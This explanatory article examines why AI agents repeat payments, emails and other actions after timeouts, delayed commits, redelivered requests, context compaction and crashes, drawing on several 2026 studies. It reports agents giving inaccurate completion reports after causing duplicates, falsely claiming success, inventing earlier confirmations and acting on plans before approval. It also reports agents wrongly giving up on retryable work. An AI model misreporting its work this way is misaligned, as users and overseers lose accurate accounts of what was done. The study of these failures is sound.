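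These results have several limits. The researchers chose the phrasings themselves, used only four invented software tasks, and turned off the models' reasoning. OpenAI may have changed the systems behind the model names during the study. The stray key in the prompt was a deliberate stress test, and nobody knows how often one turns up in real use.

A model can also behave differently over a whole task than in a single decision. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to resolve the outcome in all 128 decisions. But in LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 calls, it duplicated the write in 65% of the episodes where the first request was still in flight.

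### Why small models copy a failed call

Some repeats may have little to do with how a model interprets the error. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six small models and measured how an error message changes the probability that the model writes the same call again. Gumaan defines the *corrective gain* of the message as

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + a + o)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the failed call a. C is the context before the attempt, and C + a + o is the context after the harness adds the call and its error message o. If the model learns from the error, it is less likely to repeat the call, and G is positive.

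G was negative for all six models. Given four candidate calls, the models' average probability of choosing the one that failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models always wrote the most likely next token, they produced that exact call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate the outcome. 
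With this change, 83% of the effect remained, so the main cause was the text of the call in the context, which the models tended to copy. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help, perhaps because the call was still in its context.

This could explain some repeats by agents built on very small models. The failed calls in the experiment contained real mistakes, such as a missing argument, so they would have failed again if repeated. If a call succeeds but returns an error, though, repeating it can create a duplicate. But the largest model in the experiment had 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the frontier models in LIMBO usually checked after a timeout instead of repeating the call.

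### The opposite mistake

Models also misread unclear replies and leave work undone. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models on twelve tasks that required a lasting change, such as a booking. The first attempt at the change returned an ambiguous status. The change had taken effect in half of the episodes and not in the other half.

The models completed 67 of 180 episodes when the operation had taken effect and only 14 of 180 when it hadn't, compared with 70 of 180 with ordinary replies. In 235 of the 310 episodes in which an agent received the ambiguous reply, it neither checked nor retried successfully. Agents like these cause few duplicates after an ambiguous reply, but only because they carry on as if the action had worked, or give up. Some were also weak in general, since three of the fifteen completed none of the ordinary tasks.

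Advice about errors can have the same effect on a model. In Gupta's test, agents had to create an issue and write a report in GitLab, a platform for software projects, while the test injected errors. Agents that tried to finish too early received either a neutral reminder or a list of unfinished steps with guidance, which included the sentence "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

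In 20 matched pairs, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral reminder and failed with the guidance. All 20 involved a rate limit, a temporary refusal that lasted one or five seconds. The model only had to wait and try again, but it called no further tools and reported that it couldn't finish. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with the guidance in 17 of 215 pairs, all during bursts of server errors, and better in none. Gupta can't tell which part of the guidance was responsible, but an agent that is cautious about retries may also stop when a retry is safe and necessary.

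### Repeats without an error

Some models have repeated calls even when there was no error to misread, as in the bug reports about the Gemini voice assistant and AMD's agent software. But a few reports about particular products don't establish a general pattern.

The duplicate rate in Li's fault-free episodes was 0.0%, which suggests that current models rarely do this on short tasks. In the test without the "exactly once" sentence, the models also did every required action once in all 72 fault-free episodes.

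This evidence is reassuring but limited. Li ran one fault-free episode per model for each version of a task, or roughly 200 in the main experiment. A sample of that size could easily miss a loop that occurs once in 200 tasks. LIMBO's longest task has only about ten writes, so the results can't rule out loops in agents that run for hours.

### What agents report after a duplicate

An agent's final report is an unreliable way to detect duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent declared the task completed. In 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain, although it had been asked to list any on the form. Li points out that a person reading such a report would have had no reason to check.

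The agents weren't necessarily hiding anything. Based on Li's rates, about 1,070 of the 1,279 duplicates came from requests that were still in flight or that the transport delivered twice. After a redelivery, the agent has no sign of trouble, so "completed" honestly reports what it knows. That report is harder to excuse after a timeout, because the agent knows that one attempt went unconfirmed and could say so, even if a later check seemed to settle whether it had succeeded.

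Overconfident reports are also common when a task has failed outright. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines cases in which an agent claims success but the system's records show otherwise. On AppWorld, these false claims made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly announce when they are done. Rates ranged from 13% to 89% across models.

Having a second language model review the agent's log doesn't reliably solve this. The same research found that these reviewers tend to treat longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. If a payment request times out and the agent looks for its first attempt, finds nothing and sends the request again, the reviewer may count those extra steps as success even if the customer has paid twice.

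## Why can an agent that checks first still act twice?

After a charge times out, a careful agent looks up the customer's charges and sends a second request only if it finds none. This worked well in LIMBO when only the reply was missing. But Li found that the frontier models duplicated the write in 56% of episodes when the first request was still in progress, and in 74% when the transport (the layer that carries messages to the service) delivered the request twice. Out-of-date records can also mislead an agent that checks them.

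### The first request is still in progress

Suppose the billing agent has to collect $120 through a payment service that accepts no idempotency key. The service is busy and doesn't start processing the request for 90 seconds, the delay Li used in LIMBO's main experiment. The other times in this timeline are illustrative.

| Seconds since the first request | What happens | Charged so far |
|---|---|---|
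| 0 | The agent sends the $120 charge | $0 |
| 30 | The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout | $0 |
| 35 | The agent lists the customer's charges and finds none | $0 |
| 40 | The agent sends the charge again and gets a confirmation | $120 |
| 45 | The agent lists the charges again, finds one and reports the invoice as paid | $120 |
| 90 | The first request takes effect | $240 |

Both lookups are accurate, because there is no charge at 35 seconds and exactly one at 45. The agent would have to look again after 90 seconds to see the duplicate, but the agent has finished by then.

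Claude Opus 5.5 did much the same in one of Li's recorded episodes. Its LinkedIn announcement timed out, so it listed the recent posts, published the announcement again and listed the posts once more. It then opened a ticket, emailed the release team and reported the task as completed. The original post went up at 90 seconds.

A faster or more accurate read-back helps only a little. In one test, Li added a layer that compared each repeated write with the service's true current state, with no delay. Four models still caused duplicates in 46% of late-commit episodes, compared with 61% without the layer. Even a perfect record of what has happened so far doesn't include a request still waiting in a queue.

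Canceling the first request doesn't reliably prevent a duplicate charge. The rules in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) provide no confirmation that a cancellation worked or failed, so the client doesn't learn whether the first charge will still go through.

### Waiting from the wrong moment

Some agents in LIMBO waited before repeating a write that was still in progress, but all 123 that waited at least 60 seconds still caused a duplicate. Of these, 99% were using services whose records lag behind, and they waited as long as the tool descriptions said a new record might take to appear. But they counted that time from the error message instead of from when the first request took effect, which they had no way of knowing.

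In LIMBO's email service, for example, a sent message can take 120 seconds to appear in the Sent folder. If a request times out after 30 seconds, the email may still go out at 90 seconds and not appear in the folder until 210. An agent that waits 120 seconds after the timeout searches the folder at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends a second copy.

Agents that repeated the write within a minute of the timeout caused duplicates less often, in 69% of 297 episodes. These quick repeats probably included more writes that were idempotent or protected by a key, so the lower rate doesn't show that waiting makes duplicates more likely. Agents waited mainly where the tool descriptions mentioned a delay, and in LIMBO the writes with only a delayed read-back don't accept keys.

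### The read-back is out of date

An agent that checks an outdated record can repeat a request even if the first one finished before the timeout. To isolate this effect, Li looked at episodes in which the service had acted, the reply was lost and the agent checked before repeating the write. Agents caused duplicates in 13.4% of these episodes when the record was slow to update and in 0.8% when it updated immediately. Since the frontier models rarely duplicated a write after a lost reply, most of these duplicates probably came from weaker models or followed a misleading server error.

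Real payment services have similar delays, but they don't always affect the same kind of lookup. Stripe warns developers not to search for a charge right after making it, because new data can take up to a minute to become searchable. It recommends listing records instead. Chargebee, a subscription billing service, warns in its *Read consistency* documentation that its lists may leave out a recent write, and recommends retrieving the individual record. An agent that applied Stripe's advice to Chargebee would choose the less reliable check. Retrieving a single record requires its identifier, which for a new charge is often in the reply that went missing.

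Search results can also lag by more than the published delay. According to Stripe's *Search charges*, the search can run up to an hour behind during an outage. Requests are also more likely to time out then, so the check can be least reliable when agents most need it.

The tool descriptions in LIMBO told agents about these delays. When Li removed every statement about them, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34% across 216 matched episodes. The comparison covers several kinds of fault, so it doesn't measure the effect of outdated records alone. Still, the agents evidently used this information, which can tell them how long to wait, whereas the added "not idempotent" warnings had made almost no difference.

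Duplicates can still occur when a fixed rule replaces the model's judgment. Mansoor and colleagues tested a program that always checked whether an action had taken effect before it allowed a retry. Duplicates remained in 16% of runs with a medium rate of injected faults and in 20% with a high rate. Each figure comes from only 25 runs per task, and the researchers don't trace the remaining duplicates to particular faults. They acknowledge that the program can fail when its check reads outdated or incomplete data.

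### The transport delivers the request twice

A redelivery produces no error, so nothing prompts the agent to check. Checking before the first attempt wouldn't help, because there is nothing to find yet. If the agent checks afterward, it may find two charges and refund one, but it can't recall a second email.

The table gives the duplicate rates for both faults in LIMBO.

| Model | Request still in progress | Request delivered twice |
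|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 46% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 74% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 85% |

Eight of the nine models have almost the same rate for redelivered requests, although they differ greatly in ability. The 74% figure mostly reflects how many of the test's writes were neither idempotent nor protected by a key, so it would change with a different mix of services.

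Careful instructions made no clear difference for redelivered requests. When Li removed the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, the duplicate rate for these requests went from 74% to 75%, which could easily be chance. For requests still in progress, it rose from 58% to 71%, so a model's caution has some effect on late commits.

### Fewer duplicates without a read-back

In LIMBO, the frontier models duplicated 13% of writes on X, which has no read-back because it can't list its own posts, compared with 28% of non-idempotent writes with an immediate read-back and 31% of those with a delayed one. These figures combine lost replies, misleading server errors, late commits and half-finished batches.

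The agents did better on X because they usually asked the simulated operator. When a read-back was available, they used it in 96% of episodes if it was immediate and 89% if it was delayed, but they often treated an empty result as permission to retry. Li concludes that a read-back was worse than none if it couldn't show delayed or unfinished writes.

That conclusion depends heavily on the operator, who knows the true outcome and replies long after a 90-second request has finished. A real colleague might be asleep, or might look at the same outdated list as the agent. The result also comes from a single platform. In a separate test where the operator never replied, the overall duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator did, so the agents didn't repeat more writes when they got no reply. But that test covered all kinds of writes and can't show what would have happened on X.

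Read-backs are still worth keeping despite this result, because they are why the frontier models almost never duplicated a write after an ordinary lost reply. The danger comes from treating an empty read-back as proof that the first request will never go through.

### What checking alone cannot guarantee

Li also proves that no policy based on checking alone can both guarantee that the task gets done and rule out a duplicate, unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. The proof applies to writes that aren't idempotent and don't accept a key.

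Suppose the first request never reached the service. The agent can finish the task only by sending it again, so a policy that always finishes must resend at some point, say within ten minutes. Now suppose the first request did arrive but won't take effect for an hour. During those ten minutes the agent sees the same thing in both cases, a timeout followed by empty read-backs. It therefore resends at the same point, and the action happens twice when the first request later takes effect. Waiting two hours before resending would prevent this duplicate, but a three-hour delay would still cause one.

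In Li's notation, T is the time within which the policy finishes the task if the first request never runs, and λ is the delay before a new record becomes visible. If the first request takes effect δ after the timeout, the policy is certain to cause a duplicate whenever

δ > T + λ

If the service guarantees that every request finishes within a time Δ of the timeout, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check safely. Few services publish such a limit, according to Li, and none of LIMBO's tools do.

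A more informative read-back would also help. Liu and colleagues describe an authoritative lookup that distinguishes a failed request from one still running. It returns "not executed" only when the first attempt can no longer take effect, so an agent that gets this result can safely repeat the call.

### How far the model is to blame

How often a late commit leads to a duplicate still depends partly on the model. GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of these cases, less than half the frontier average. In one recorded episode, it faced the same unconfirmed LinkedIn post as Claude Opus 5.5 but asked the operator instead of publishing again, and the announcement appeared once. Across LIMBO's late-commit episodes, agents that never repeated the write finished the task without a duplicate in 99% of 84 cases.

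Those agents succeeded because the first request eventually went through. If it had never arrived, doing nothing would have left the work undone. In Zhu and colleagues' test of ambiguous replies, when the operation hadn't taken effect, there were eight of the twelve tasks that no agent completed even once. A model that never repeats a call therefore isn't necessarily reasoning better than one that checks and tries again. If the service accepts no key and nobody can say what happened, the agent has to risk either a duplicate or an unfinished task.

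Li used a Shapley decomposition, which divides the variation a statistical model explains among its inputs, to estimate how much of the variation in duplicates each factor accounted for. For faults where an immediate read-back could show whether the request had taken effect, the choice of language model accounted for 53% of the explained variation and the tool contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivered requests, the language model accounted for 8% and the contract for 81%. These shares depend on the faults and services Li chose.

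A duplicate therefore doesn't prove that a model misread an error. The agent in the timeline didn't treat the timeout as a failure. It looked for the first charge and repeated it only after finding nothing. Its only mistake was to treat the empty list as final, and the service gave it no better way to check whether the charge had gone through. With a redelivered request, the agent may have made no mistake. Much of the responsibility then lies with the people who designed the service. In LIMBO, only two of the eleven non-idempotent write paths accept an idempotency key, and Li thinks many real services offer even fewer.

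## What happens when the record of a finished action is summarised away?

An agent can repeat an action after receiving a clear confirmation if compaction later removes that confirmation from its context. The model then has no information about the finished action unless something else in its context mentions it.

### How compaction works

Developers measure a model's *context window*, the most text it can read at once, in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Every tool call and every reply uses up some of the window. In the notation of *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a harness compacts the context when

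ℓ(H) ≥ α · L

Here H is the history so far, ℓ(H) is its length in tokens, L is the size of the window, and α is the fraction of the window that may fill up before the harness replaces H with something shorter. Coding agents usually wait until the window is 90 to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

Salle and colleagues ran their experiments in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. OpenCode checks after each of the model's turns whether the number of tokens used has reached a set budget. If it has, OpenCode prompts the model to summarize its work so far, then opens a fresh context containing the developers' standing instructions, the summary, and an instruction to continue. The user's original request and all earlier confirmations disappear unless the model wrote them into the summary. *Context Compaction Theory*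 (2026) notes that whatever compaction discards is unavailable to the model at every later step.

The researchers also tested a version that, between summaries, keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool replies and replaces older ones with the words "Old tool result content cleared". The name and details of each call remain. An agent could then see that it had called the email tool for a customer, but not whether the call had worked, much as it would after a timeout.

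Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the model more information after a compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes the message it showed after one in November. Claude Code kept the most recent messages word for word and told the model where to find the full transcript. It also warned that the summary didn't cover those recent messages and might be out of date, then asked the model to carry on "as if the break never happened".

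### Forty customers, forty-five emails

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to tell 40 customers about a price change. The agent works down a numbered list, reads each customer's account history and writes a personal email. The histories are long, so the context fills up and the harness compacts it after the 25th email. The model's summary includes the line "about half notified, continue with the rest".

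Half of 40 is 20, so the agent resumes with the 21st customer. It sends 20 more emails, gets 20 confirmations and reports that it has notified all 40 customers. The report is true, but the agent has sent 45 emails, and customers 21 to 25 have each received two. No call failed, so an error log would be empty. If the agent had guessed too high and resumed with the 31st customer, nobody would have received a second email, but customers 26 to 30 would have received none.

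A more careful summary might not have prevented this. In a harness that keeps recent messages separately, as Claude Code does, the summary could correctly give the count as 20 while the kept messages showed five more emails. An agent that relied on the summary alone would still start at customer 21.

A summary can lose four kinds of information about finished work, and each leads to a different mistake.

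| Information lost | Before compaction | In the summary | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Confirmation for customer 25 | No mention of customer 25 | The agent emails customer 25 again |
| Identifier | The message ID of that email | "Customer 25 notified" | The agent can't look up the message if a doubt arises |
| Position | Next is customer 26 | "About half notified" | The agent resumes at customer 21 |
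| Uncertainty | Email to customer 17 timed out, outcome unknown | "Customer 17 failed" | The agent emails customer 17 again without checking |

The agent can often recover a lost completion or position by searching the Sent folder. A lost identifier is harder to replace, especially a random idempotency key that the agent would need for a safe retry. Losing the uncertainty is probably the most deceptive of the four losses, because the summary presents an open question as fact, so the agent has no reason to check it.

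The same problem arises when one model takes over a job from another. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. If its successor starts over, it pays the invoice again, and if it assumes the job is done, it never sends the receipt. A summary with the words "invoice handled" could lead to either mistake because it doesn't specify which steps were finished.

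### Do agents repeat themselves after compaction?

A direct test would count the duplicates when agents send emails or charge cards and their contexts are compacted partway through. LIMBO didn't include compaction. The closest experiments covered repeated queries, handoffs between models and abandoned plans, so they support parts of the explanation but don't give a duplicate rate.

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, gave seven models 1,514 data-analysis tasks and switched compaction on and off. Their compaction is unusually aggressive, because the model rewrites a short working memory after every step. With compaction on, agents were more likely to repeat an action exactly. The share of runs with an exact repeat rose by 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 12 for GPT-6 Astra and 10 for GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model.

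GPT-5.5 answered one question in five to seven calls without compaction. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to verify it. Average accuracy changed by at most about two points in any group of models, so a test that scored only the final answers would have missed most of this extra work.

Forgetting explains only some of the repeats. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash mostly repeated actions to fetch something that a rewrite of their memory had dropped. But in 81% of their repeats, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 still had the value in memory and were checking it again. A better summary would therefore help the Gemini and GLM models much more than the GPT models.

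These agents were running queries and calculations, which they could repeat without harm. A model that reruns a query to check the result might, if unsure whether an email was sent, search the Sent folder instead of sending the email again, which is also harmless. The results show that compaction can cause repetition, but not that agents would repeat a charge as readily as a query.

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tests a repeated write. In its benchmark, HSC-Bench, one model has to finish a job that another model started. In some tasks, the first model has already updated the delivery address on a simulated order. The second model receives either the end of the original transcript or a structured record of facts, completed actions and remaining work.

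The researchers examined 19 tasks in which both the transcript and the structured record clearly showed the completed update. Six models each continued all 19 tasks from the structured record, and 2 of the 114 continuations updated the address again. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus each did this once, on the same task. No model did so when working from the transcript.

Two cases are too few to show that the structured record made matters worse, and writing the same address twice probably leaves the order unchanged. Still, they show that an agent can repeat a write even when it can see the record of the first one. Across the wider set of tasks, the structured record raised the share of correct reports about completed actions from 77.3% to 87.3%, but the share of runs with the right number of updates barely changed, from 95.5% to 95.3%.

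### When a summary changes what the agent believes

Woolford and Suzuki followed one decision across a compaction in a recorded coding session. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B had worked out how to fix a copy-and-paste problem but hadn't yet built the solution when its context filled up. After the compaction, it told the user that the approach it had chosen was impossible.

The researchers restored the session to the moment before the compaction and reran it from there. Without compaction, the agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs. After a standard summary, written by the model in the coding agent Pi, it did so in 13 of 35 runs. With the researchers' own method, which keeps the agent's visible words and a short form of each call in the original order, it did so in 24 of 35.

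Of the 35 standard summaries, 26 stated as fact that the approach couldn't work, although the agent had already found a way to make it work. Some agents then adopted the claim as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed. The same kind of error in a summary would turn "outcome unknown" into "failed" in the mailing example. However, how negative a summary was didn't clearly predict whether the Qwen agent dropped its plan.

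In one run, the agent used another compaction tool that could search the earlier history. It got back only part of what it needed and concluded that something it had already verified had "never actually been verified". An agent that wrongly concluded a payment had never been made might make it again.

The study covers only one session and one decision, and the researchers designed the method that did best. The outcome was also an abandoned plan rather than a repeated action. The study is useful here mainly because it includes the 15 uncompacted runs for comparison, which make it hard to attribute the outcome to the model's ordinary lapses in recall.

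### Lost instructions

Researchers have measured the loss of instructions more thoroughly than the loss of completed actions. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and by the tenth summary about two were gone. Each summary builds on the one before it, so a dropped rule doesn't come back.

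They also looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of the instructions, losing only 6% of those about what to build but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. "Email each customer only once" is an instruction about how to work.

Summarising may therefore cause duplicates indirectly. Agents in LIMBO caused more duplicates without the "exactly once" sentence. A summary that drops a similar sentence might have the same effect, but none of these studies tested this.

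*Governance Decay* (2026) tests whether losing safety rules leads to unsafe tool calls. Its benchmark, ConstraintRot, presents the same trigger with the rule present, compacted, absent, or pinned so that compaction can't remove it. This separates the effect of compaction from the effect of a long context. The evidence is related to duplicate actions but not direct, since an agent that breaks a forgotten rule hasn't necessarily done anything twice.

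Summaries can also include instructions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found that two open-weight models included permissions with no basis in the record in 0.1% and 1.3% of their summaries. An invented permission to resend an invoice could cause a duplicate, but at these rates that would be uncommon.

### The Claude Code bug of April 2026

The best-documented fault of this general kind in a real product deleted the model's reasoning, not its record of actions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on March 26 the company changed how Claude Code resumed sessions that had been inactive for more than an hour. The change was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it deleted older reasoning again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block.

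If a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

This account is stronger evidence than a user's complaint, because Anthropic could inspect the code and identify the cause. It shows that a harness can make an agent repetitive by removing part of its context, with no change to the model. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

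The bug is weaker evidence about duplicates, because Anthropic mentions no repeated email, order or payment. Anthropic says the bug deleted only reasoning, so a confirmation that an email had been sent should have stayed in the context. The company also made two other changes that spring that worsened the product, so it is hard to tell how much of the reported trouble came from this one.

### What users report

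Some users report that agents repeat work after compaction. Woolford and Suzuki cite a January 2026 bug report with the complaint in its title that Claude Code "often tries to re-do what it had just been working on". They list redone work as a recurring complaint, along with forgotten instructions, revived ideas that the user had rejected, and plans that the agent carried out before the user approved them.

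The last of these resembles the lost uncertainty in the mailing example, since a plan that was on hold until someone answered becomes a plan to carry out. But such reports can't be used to judge how common the problem is, because people seldom file one when a compaction goes well. A user may also blame compaction for a mistake the model would have made anyway. In coding, the repeated work is often an edit or a test, which wastes time but doesn't reach a customer.

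### Can a good summary prevent this?

Summaries produced by compaction can keep finished actions. In Sourati and colleagues' tests on business data, most models kept 92 to 100% of their computed values after each rewrite. A fixed format can also protect details that prose tends to blur. The handoff notes in *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, have separate fields for completed work, observed evidence and remaining uncertainty. In this format, the timeout for customer 17 would have its own place.

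In HSC-Bench, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 42.8% of tasks with a prose summary, 52.1% with a structured record of the same maximum length, and 57.9% with the full history. Some of the prose summaries were cut short to fit, but GPT-5.4 still scored higher on average with the structured record when the researchers compared only tasks with complete summaries and equal information.

Even a small chance of losing a confirmation can add up over a long job. A confirmation with a 98% chance of surviving each compaction would have only an 82% chance of surviving ten, if each loss were independent. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold.

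A correct summary also doesn't guarantee correct behavior. *AutoCompact* (2026), which trains coding agents to choose when to compact, warns that an agent may repeat exploration it has already completed even when its summary is accurate. The two repeated address updates in HSC-Bench are examples of the same failure, but with write operations.

### Can the agent look it up?

An agent could instead save its full history to a file and consult it when needed. Salle and colleagues tried this, and it didn't beat an ordinary summary for any model. On one benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.24 with the file, compared with 0.38 with a summary. Those scores measure finished research code, so they don't show whether the file would have prevented a duplicate email.

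Woolford and Suzuki's results suggest that access to the earlier history may not be enough if agents don't know what kind of information they have lost. Their method gives agents a tool for searching that history and text explaining what the compaction removed. Agents with both made 37 searches, 8 of them about earlier decisions. Agents with only the tool also made 37 searches, but none were about decisions. Six of the eight searches about decisions returned the original plan, and five of those six agents adopted it immediately and carried it out.

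The service's own records are better evidence of what happened than the agent's notes, but they can be as out of date after a compaction as after a timeout. If the Sent folder in the mailing example lagged like the one in Li's simulated email service, an agent that searched it right after the compaction would probably find the emails to customers 21 to 23 but might miss the latest one or two. The agent could avoid this by waiting a few minutes before searching, since it has no request still in progress. A list of completed actions that the harness keeps outside the context would not depend on the model's memory.

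The agent also needs a reason to search. A summary such as "about half notified" is vague enough to prompt a check, but "customers 1 to 20 notified" looks precise, so an agent is less likely to question it even if it is five customers out of date.

### Do newer models cope better?

Newer models have larger context windows, so many jobs finish before the harness compacts anything. They may also recover better after compaction. Salle and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. Forcing compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens barely changed their scores. GPT-5.4's scores stayed steady even in runs with 16 or more compactions, whereas those of the older GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline after about eight. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about 0.5 of the three anti-cheating rules per summary, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

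But these tasks were unusually easy to resume after compaction, because the agents were writing code and their progress stayed on disk, where they could reread it. Salle and colleagues themselves call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". An agent sending emails can check its earlier work this way only if the email service lets it search what it has sent.

Other results are less encouraging. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models in Sourati and colleagues' test, still repeated identical actions more often with compaction on. Woolford and Suzuki reran their coding session with GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer model than any that Salle and colleagues tested. After a standard summary, Terra continued the original plan in none of 20 runs, compared with 13 of 35 for the small Qwen model. All of Terra's summaries described the unfinished work as a completed investigation. Terra continued the plan in 14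 of 20 runs when the context instead kept the agent's own earlier words and calls in order.

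## Why do agents reissue calls after a crash or restart?

An agent can also lose the record of a finished action when its harness stops because a server crashes, runs out of memory or restarts for an update. If the run resumes from a checkpoint saved before a charge, it will reach that charge again.

Saving checkpoints more often shortens the time between a charge and the next checkpoint but doesn't eliminate it. The charge changes the payment service's database, while the checkpoint changes the harness's storage. Unless both can change in a single step, one has to come first, and a crash can happen between them.

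### Where the crash falls

Developers can choose when the harness saves its progress. For the billing agent's $120 charge, it could save "paid" after the reply arrives, save "paid" before sending the request, or save "sending" before the request and "paid" after the reply. The table shows what happens if the harness crashes and then resumes from its saved state alone.

| When the harness crashes | Charged so far | "Paid" saved after the reply | "Paid" saved before sending | "Sending" saved first, then "paid" |
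|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the request leaves | $0 | Correct, one charge | Lost action, no charge | Unknown |
| Request sent, card not yet charged | $0 | Duplicate if the first request completes | Correct if the first request completes | Unknown |
| Card charged, reply not yet saved | $120 | Duplicate | Correct | Unknown |
| After the last save | $120 | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The crash in the third row is the classic cause of a duplicate after a restart. Saving "paid" before sending the request avoids it, but then a crash before the request is sent leaves an unpaid invoice marked as paid. Saving "sending" first avoids both problems. After a crash in any of the first three rows, the saved state contains one request with an unknown outcome, so the harness can look up the charge before doing anything else.

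Checkpoints that cover several calls make duplicates more likely. If the harness saves once per step and one step bills three customers, a run that crashes after the second charge resumes from the first. It then charges the first two customers again, even though both confirmations had arrived.

### A test with deliberate crashes

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured these outcomes in November with a purpose-built harness. Xu injected ten types of fault, including crashes before and after an action, lost replies, repeated deliveries, invalid permissions and failed writes to the harness's own files. In a simulated service, the agent could add an alert, create or update a ticket, or move a case to its next stage. The service kept a separate log of every action, so Xu could check the harness's records against it. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux, including 4,000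 on each without a fault.

The full version of the harness records each action before sending it, attaches an idempotency key that the service honors, and looks up the outcome after a crash. Xu calls the lookup *reconciliation*. Three simpler versions have none of these protections. Of two further versions, one removes only the record of actions from the full harness, and the other removes only reconciliation.

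| Version of the harness | Action repeated | Action happened but missing from the record | Outcome left ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Each of the three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Full, without the record of actions | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Full, without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The totals differ because each outcome applies only to certain faults. The counts were the same on both platforms, but the two runs used the same cases and code, so the second run is mainly a check on the first.

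Without its record of actions, the harness still caused no duplicates because the service recognized the keys. But it recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, while the full version recovered in all 300. Without reconciliation, the harness also caused no duplicates, but after each of the 100 crashes it couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect.

An idempotency key prevents a second request from charging the customer again, but the harness can't determine from the key alone whether the first request succeeded. Until the harness confirms the outcome, the agent can't safely mark the invoice as paid, send a receipt or tell the customer that the payment failed.

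Part of this result comes from Xu's design, in which the harness reports the outcome of an unfinished action as ambiguous and doesn't resend the request. Services like Stripe return the saved reply when they receive a repeated idempotency key, so resending the request with the same key would often also resolve the ambiguity.

The simpler versions left fewer outcomes ambiguous than the version without reconciliation, probably because performing the action a second time usually produced a confirmation.

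The figure of 117 in 200 depends on which actions Xu included, so it isn't the chance that a crash will cause a duplicate. In a later supplement on lost and delayed replies, for example, each simpler version repeated 66 of 100 actions, while the full version repeated none. The 66 were all 32 alerts and all 34 ticket updates. None of the 34 case moves happened twice, because the service rejects a move from a stage the case has already left. Repeating a ticket update may also change nothing, so only the 32 extra alerts clearly had a lasting effect.

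With its protections, the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also doesn't mark an action as finished without saved evidence, so when Xu made the writes that save this evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

All the trials reuse 24 constructed cases, and Xu built both the harness and the simulated service. More importantly for agents, no language model ran during the trials. Xu gave every version the same 96 prerecorded model responses, so each repeat was an exact copy of the original request. The study doesn't test how a live model would continue after a crash. The model might look up the action, skip it, or write the request differently, which could also change its key.

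### What a resumed run repeats

How many calls an agent repeats after a crash depends on how the harness resumes. Some harnesses restart the program from the beginning but supply the saved reply for each call that finished before the crash, instead of contacting the service again. In these systems, only a call with no saved reply is at risk of running twice.

Replay works only if the program reaches the same calls in the same order each time, and a program driven by a language model may not. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, a guide to running agents on such a system, therefore has developers make each step either workflow code, which must be deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same steps), or an activity, which the system can retry automatically. Model calls and charges belong in activities. An activity that charges a card and crashes before its result is safely stored can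 still run twice.

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, divides an agent's work into steps called nodes. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, when a node pauses to ask a person something, LangGraph reruns the whole node from its first line once the person answers. This can cause duplicates even without a crash. Suppose a node emails a customer about a new contract and then asks a manager to approve it. When the manager clicks "approve", the customer gets the email again. If the node asks for two approvals after sending the email, the customer gets it three times.

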